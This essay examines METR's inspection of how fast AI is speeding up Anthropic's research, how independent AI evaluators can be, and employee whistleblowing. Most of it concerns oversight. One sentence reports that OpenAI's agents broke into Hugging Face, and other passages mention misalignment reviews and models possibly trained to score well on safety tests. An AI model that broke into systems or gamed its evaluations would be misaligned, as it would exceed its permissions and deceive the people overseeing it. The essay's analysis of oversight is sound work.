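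METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor basis for judging its own. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate of 1.9.

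On its own, the published benchmark evidence makes some acceleration likely and a doubling plausible. METR's confidence in the doubling came partly from evidence it couldn't publish.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Developers can improve their models faster by spending more on compute, without any help from AI. METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of faster improvement in Anthropic's models, since it had seen how much compute Anthropic used. Outsiders couldn't have done this, because Anthropic doesn't publish those figures.

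The cause of the acceleration was harder to determine. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

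The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's speed. If Anthropic now makes two units of progress in the time it once took to make one, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, Anthropic would make 1.2 units in that time, so AI would be multiplying its speed by about 1.7, and other changes would account for the rest. Whether AI has "doubled" Anthropic's progress can therefore depend on whether its current speed is compared with its past speed or with the speed it would have now without AI.

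METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described early signs that this might change soon. Most of the acceleration so far came from people working with AI. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which is the most important one for estimating how soon AGI might arrive.

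### What a doubling implies about the researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so the two growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must supply 1.5 units of progress instead of 0.5, so they must be improving three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about AI's share.

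Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. In the formula economists usually use for such cases, methods then improve at a rate proportional to the square root of the amount of work, so improving them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

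The result depends heavily on how much researchers' work counts, which nobody has measured well. If it counted for two thirds instead of half, the range would be about 3 to 5, and if it counted for one third, the range would be 8 to 27. Cotra notes that 10 is close to the average estimate from Anthropic's staff in October, which was that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. But staff gave those estimates by adding emoji to messages in the company's chat program, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Because the formula can give such different results, the match may well be a coincidence.

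Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's public statement that its staff were producing eight times as much code as before. He calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the condition is hard to meet because AI often writes long-winded code. A doubling is Kwa's minimum, but by Cotra's reckoning, doubling what researchers get done wouldn't be nearly enough to double the pace of the company's progress.

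### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when progress doubles in speed. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses it when two conditions are both met: progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, says that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before, partly because its best tests had stopped distinguishing between models. In the public text, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated this.

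METR read the private version too. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate in it of just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said it was plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but also with 1.2, and a reader who knew nothing else would probably have imagined something well short of the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Only an inspector could find this kind of problem, because outsiders could see that the sentence was vague but couldn't know how close to the threshold the company thought it was.

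Anthropic's private estimate was also uncertain, and a company that announced a doubling too early could mislead people just as badly. But Anthropic could have published the range without revealing research secrets.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Cotra went further in November, writing that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold, judging by METR's assessment and the wording of the policy.

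One reason to doubt her reading is that Anthropic's policy and METR use different baselines. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, while METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which it said may have been an unusually slow stretch for the company. If progress in an earlier period had been 20% faster than that average, for example, double the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest rate. The evidence needed to settle this is probably in the material that readers can't see.

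In the same week that METR published, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it might soon reach the threshold. The inspection may have led to the change, or both may have followed from the same internal data. Investors had the warning before the shares went on sale.

### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR lists the kinds of material it saw but couldn't describe, including intermediate measurements from training, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

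Anthropic could redact evidence but couldn't change METR's conclusions. METR also had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it is about, which they usually don't know when a company stays silent.

Redactions made after an inspection also do less damage than refusals during one. METR had already seen the redacted evidence when it settled on a factor of two, so removing it made the conclusion harder to check but couldn't have distorted it. Inspectors can reach a distorted conclusion if they never see the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through the inspection, which would have covered how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a view on that division,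 so outsiders still have to rely on the company's own account of it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, especially for anyone worried about a race between developers. It is less convincing for withholding a summary of which bottlenecks METR looked for and didn't find, unless that summary would reveal the method. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in exchange for getting any report at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

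The redacted evidence may be less decisive than the redactions make it seem. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Someone who read all the evidence might not have arrived at two.

For now, readers largely have to take METR's word for the published conclusion, so its credibility matters. METR admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. It criticised Anthropic's redactions anyway, and said that the company's public report understated the acceleration, which makes METR more believable when it agrees with the company. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

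It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high figure could attract investors before the company's planned share sale later that month, and it supported chief executive Dario Amodei's recent call for the whole industry to slow down. But it was also a sign that Anthropic was nearing its own danger threshold while speeding up. Because the company had reasons to want either a high or a low figure, there is less cause to suspect that it steered METR towards one.

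The result was higher than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the limits on METR's access but still considers the central finding significant. That seems right for well-specified tasks, but METR was unsure how far the result applies to messier work. Models do much worse at such work, and AGI would have to do it too.

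### Google DeepMind without an inspector

Without this kind of inspection, readers have to rely on a company's account of its own progress. In October 2026, for example, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It said that AI wrote most of its production code but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes, and that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

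The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its most senior executives, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. The News International describes the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

There are innocent ways to reconcile the two statements. Google released several models between them, so the facts may have changed. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant only that AI now does much of the work, and progress could still be steady if the work is getting harder. Or the company may have been cautious in a document about risk and enthusiastic in an interview about its products. Each explanation implies something different about how fast Google DeepMind is moving, and outsiders can't tell which is correct.

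An inspector with the access METR had at Anthropic could compare the scores of internal models before and after October, check how much compute went into them, and ask the staff what had changed. Google took part in METR's four-company exercise, but the exercise dealt with rogue agents and ended in March. METR's figure for Anthropic can't substitute for one from Google, because the two companies may use AI differently and may have started from different rates of progress.

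More inspections of this kind may follow. In a September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside all the leading developers and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Chan and Huamani report that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Such access would not settle who decides what the evaluators can publish, and at Anthropic the company decided that for most of the evidence that mattered.

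## Whether an auditor can be independent of the company it inspects

An inspector who needs the inspected company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. It is hard to learn from AI inspections how much this distorts the findings, because there have been few of them and nobody knows what the correct findings would be. In other industries, researchers have taken their own measurements and compared them with what auditors reported.

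### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

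The old system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and factories paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

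The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the two sets of readings matched. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

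Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Suppose half of all readings really were within the limit and auditors reported those honestly. A reading reported as within the limit would then be correct 63% of the time under the old system (50 out of 79) and 89% of the time under the new one (50 out of 56).

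The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator, cut their emissions.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This matters for AI because debates about evaluators often focus on their character.

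Duflo and her colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes depended on each other. Rechecks alone would do little, for example, if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor customers. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries, but they cite some similar evidence from finance. It comes from a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

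### Industry money in drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence on how a sponsor's money affects research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined it in a 2017 review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials.

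Lundh's team found that industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report results that favoured the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the figures for industry-funded studies would be about 64% and 67%. That gap is smaller than the one in the cancer-drug study that Goldman cites. An earlier version of the review, which *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises, also found that industry-funded studies were less likely to find harms, but by 2017 the evidence on harms was too uncertain to support that.

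More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, and in 80% of trials where industry shared the cost. Bias may not explain all of the difference, because companies are more willing to pay the full cost of testing a drug that already looks promising.

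Lundh's team found that industry-funded drug trials did about as well as others on the usual checks of quality. A sponsor can still influence the result by choosing a weak rival drug for comparison, or by deciding which trials to publish. An AI evaluator who follows a sound method also makes choices that can influence the result, and METR had to make several to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up.

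Money may affect what researchers conclude more than what they measure. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of 19 industry-funded studies concluded in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, though chance could just about explain this difference in conclusions. If the pattern is general, readers should trust an auditor's data more than its verdict. When METR inspected Anthropic, readers got the verdict but not most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company redacted it.

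### An experiment on disclosure

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in an experiment published in 2005. Volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely.

Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The guessers allowed for some of the bias but not enough, so their guesses were worse with the disclosure than without it.

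Cain and his colleagues thought disclosure might lead advisers to exaggerate for two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. Exaggerating may also feel more acceptable to the adviser because the listener has had fair warning.

The participants were strangers in a laboratory who had no reputation to protect. The effect is probably weaker for an AI evaluator, which will publish again next year and whose disclosures reach rivals, journalists and critics who can look for slanted findings. But disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and many of the safeguards on AI evaluators are disclosures.

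### The case against METR

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no and makes four main arguments.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the standard for financial auditors, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports other ties. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married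 to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

The second is about money. METR accepts free tokens from developers, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. It also has an indirect link to Anthropic through donors. Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of work on AI safety, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the charity funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects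 that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

Gyges also argues that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges's last objection is that METR has no authority. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't refuse its supervisor access.

### How well the case holds up

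A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the Hugging Face investigation ended, and METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers. That funding policy addresses the concern about direct payment. The free tokens are a lesser problem when METR uses them to test the supplier's own model, since somebody has to pay to run it. They matter more if METR comes to depend on them for its other research.

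The donor link is weaker evidence of bias than its long treatment in Gyges's essay suggests. It would distort a finding only if METR believed that a charity several steps away would punish it for hurting Anthropic's share price. Selection is a more likely problem, because donors who worry about AI tend to fund people who share the worry, and people who think AI is dangerous usually also think it is becoming very capable. This would push evaluators towards concluding that AGI is close, as a financial stake in the industry would. But METR has also produced results that point the other way, such as its 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down.

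METR's published criticism of Anthropic is better evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers don't want. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Both organisations deserve credit for that, but if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher review, readers might not have known it existed.

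In its report on four developers, METR acknowledges that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It let any company withdraw at any point without the public finding out. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of this suggests that they were false. But readers can't rule out that a fifth company joined and withdrew after an embarrassing discovery.

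The argument about size is less convincing. In Gujarat, a four-person team visited each factory for about one day in each of three seasons, and that was enough for fairly honest reports when someone else checked a sample. An auditor doesn't need to watch everything if the company can't predict or control what the auditor will look at. METR had no such guarantee at Anthropic, which could refuse its requests.

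The most practical defence of evaluators like METR is that hardly anyone else can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. The alternatives have problems too. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the skill, but also an interest in finding fault and learning their rivals' secrets. An accounting or consulting firm would have fewer friends at the developers, but it may want to do business with them.

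A shortage of experts may justify using METR now, but it doesn't make METR independent or show that banking supervision is a good comparison. Gyges is right about this, and the lack of authority is the most serious of the four objections. But Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison a malicious lie, because Amodei could have sincerely believed that access was the important part.

### Rules the evaluators wrote for themselves

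In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations including METR, published an open letter on conditions for this kind of work, with more than 100 signatures. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would let evaluators keep full editorial control. It would bar developers from owning or governing them, doing other significant business with them, or making payment depend on the findings. The signatories also want developers to bring in several evaluators and let them explain publicly where they disagree.

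Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this, saying that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies had announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on other business.

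The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that it leaves large gaps, including an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns it, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control it. The standard's rules on family, friends and colleagues are lenient, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

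Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister. He gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father also invests in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The story is exaggerated, but the job offer is plausible. A METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the inspection there.

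Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also complains that the same people keep appearing, and gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at a charitable funder, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. These overlaps mean that two evaluators who agree may be less independent of each other than they appear, and that some of the forecasters and evaluators a reader might compare share a founder or a funder. Such careers are normal in a small field, however, and don't show that anyone softened a finding.

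A pending job offer or the hope of another invitation gives an evaluator a direct reason to please the company during the evaluation, as repeat business did for the auditors in Gujarat. A former job at the company is a milder problem, and a strict rule against it would exclude some of the people who best understand how the models work. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company would remove the hope of another invitation, which longer disclosure forms would not do.

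### What companies can still block

The terms that METR has worked under vary a lot, even within one year.

| Work by METR in 2026 | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|
| Report on four developers, May | Withhold non-public information or leave silently, but not block publication |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit it before METR approved the final version |
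| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto it or redact any part |
| Work inside Anthropic under the terms announced in October | Require some redactions, but not block publication |

The row for September comes from a note that METR (2026) attached to its summary, which it wrote without payment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes the newest terms, which give six METR staff access close to an employee's and give the company no veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Giving up the veto is an improvement because the company can no longer suppress an entire report, but it still decides whether the six people stay.

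OpenAI has moved more slowly. Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors, who include METR and Apollo Research, but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. No rule enforced that promise, so OpenAI could decide what terms to sign.

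### A plan for real audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more formal system. It defines an audit as an outside party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, against relevant standards and with deep access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, the lead author, also co-wrote the Marcus–Brundage tasks. The more than 40 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, so some likely auditors helped write the proposed rules for auditors.

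Brundage and his colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

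METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the first, because it used a lot of non-public information and looked beyond any single model. But METR didn't run the unreleased models, so it was far from able to rule out deception. Readers could have seen this at a glance if the assessment had carried such a label.

Brundage and his colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial relationships. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose accrediting auditors and setting up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would have government-approved standards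 and could revoke accreditation.

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | Standard contracts to discourage shopping around | Anthropic invites METR |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | Alternatives to payment by the company, still to be worked out | Donations, plus free use of models |
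| Checks on the auditor | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings | Oversight body and published assessments of audit quality | Critics can check only what is public |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay for accurate auditors | Accreditation that the oversight body can revoke | Reputation |
| Recipient of the findings | Regulator that can close a factory | Company boards, the public and sometimes regulators | Anthropic and the public |

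The proposal has some version of every feature in the Gujarat design, but several are weaker. Its oversight body is modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since 2002. That body decides who may perform audits, and it investigates and fines auditors. But Duflo and her colleagues point out that the reform that created it didn't change auditors' basic incentives. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Gujarat's old system had qualifications, certificates, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of being struck off, and 29% of its audits still contained false readings. Unless somebody other than the company picks and pays the auditor, accreditation and cooling-off periods could easily fail in the same way.

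In principle, every developer above a certain size could pay into a fund, and a public body could draw evaluators at random from an approved list. Pleasing one company would then not make an evaluator more likely to get its next contract. But the list would be short, and developers would object to revealing their most valuable secrets to an evaluator they hadn't chosen.

### Whether there is anything to recheck

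The Gujarat design depended on a second team being able to repeat a measurement and get nearly the same number. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI is premature because the science is so undeveloped. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. They publish scores on tests of how well their models behave, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works at METR, so she is also playing down what her own employer can offer. She wants more of the evidence made public, so that other researchers can argue over it and develop better methods.

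Rechecking could work for some parts of an inspection of AI research acceleration. A second team could rerun an unreleased model on a random sample of benchmarks, or compare the reported computing power with the machines' logs. It couldn't recheck the overall estimate of acceleration in the same way, because honest analysts with the same data might reasonably disagree about it. Paying evaluators to match each other's estimates would be a mistake, since they could do that most easily by copying.

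### What the law requires

American law, as enacted in 2025, does not require developers to undergo an independent audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies some reason to be careful about what they publish.

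New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's approach of requiring companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. That office might commission audits itself, but the law as signed doesn't require developers to.

The European Union goes further. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they look for an evaluator and can't find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The developer still chooses the evaluator. But from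 August 2026, the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of these arrangements, this comes closest to Gujarat's, because experts the Commission appoints don't need the developer's invitation to return.

The US federal government relies on companies' promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and a White House official told Curi that the companies understand best what the government's voluntary framework requires. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, replied that public transparency shouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill. The state and European laws focus on serious harm, so a developer could comply with all of them and pass a strict audit without the public learning how close it thinks it is to AGI.

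## What former and current employees can tell

Employees work with the unreleased models every day, whereas inspectors spend a few weeks inside a company and see what it agrees to show them. Some employees talk to outsiders, and they may lose money or a career by doing so, which makes their warnings more believable, as with any statement against interest. But if employees stand to lose too much by talking, hardly any will do it, and outsiders may not realise that they are missing information.

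### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, unless they signed an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes these agreements, which seem to have dated from 2017. The equity could be worth millions of dollars, and Gizmodo reports that some people had only a week to decide whether to sign.

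Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. His equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements in Vox on 17 May, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. So Kokotajlo seems to have kept his, but he expected to lose it when he refused to sign. He still wasn't entirely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

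Sam Altman apologised for the clause and said he hadn't known about it, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained documents with such provisions, reportedly signed by Altman and other executives. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, according to Windows Central. The company removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

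Before Piper's article, the lack of criticism from former OpenAI staff should have reassured outsiders very little, since people had signed the same agreement whether or not they had serious worries. According to AIWI, over 500 people may have signed it.

Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it was removing them and would not enforce those already signed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether they say clearly that such contracts can't stop staff from reporting safety problems. In January 2026 Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they hadn't disclosed any such protection. Silence from xAI's former staff is therefore weaker evidence that there are no safety problems than silence from Anthropic's.

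### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems but have little duty to share it. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
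- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at either company, and he still works there.

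William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that February, explained the principles in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it might bar critics from ever selling their equity. A private company can control who sells its shares and when, so it could punish a critic without cancelling their equity.

CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for writing about contracts instead of the dangers of AI. The signatories' letter describes no particular model, test or incident, so it doesn't help in judging how close AGI is. But people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have published such details, and the letter was a protest against those restrictions.

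The exception for trade secrets limits what the public could learn even from a company that accepted the first three principles. An unreleased model's score is useful evidence about AGI, and a company would want to keep it from its rivals. The fourth principle might protect someone who published it, but only if the score concerned a risk and other channels had failed.

### The warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there and an earlier job at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his first Anthropic equity would have vested. As he pointed out, he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still held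 equity in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared it would come under pressure to do so.

Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks added that employees were generally more concerned the more senior they were.

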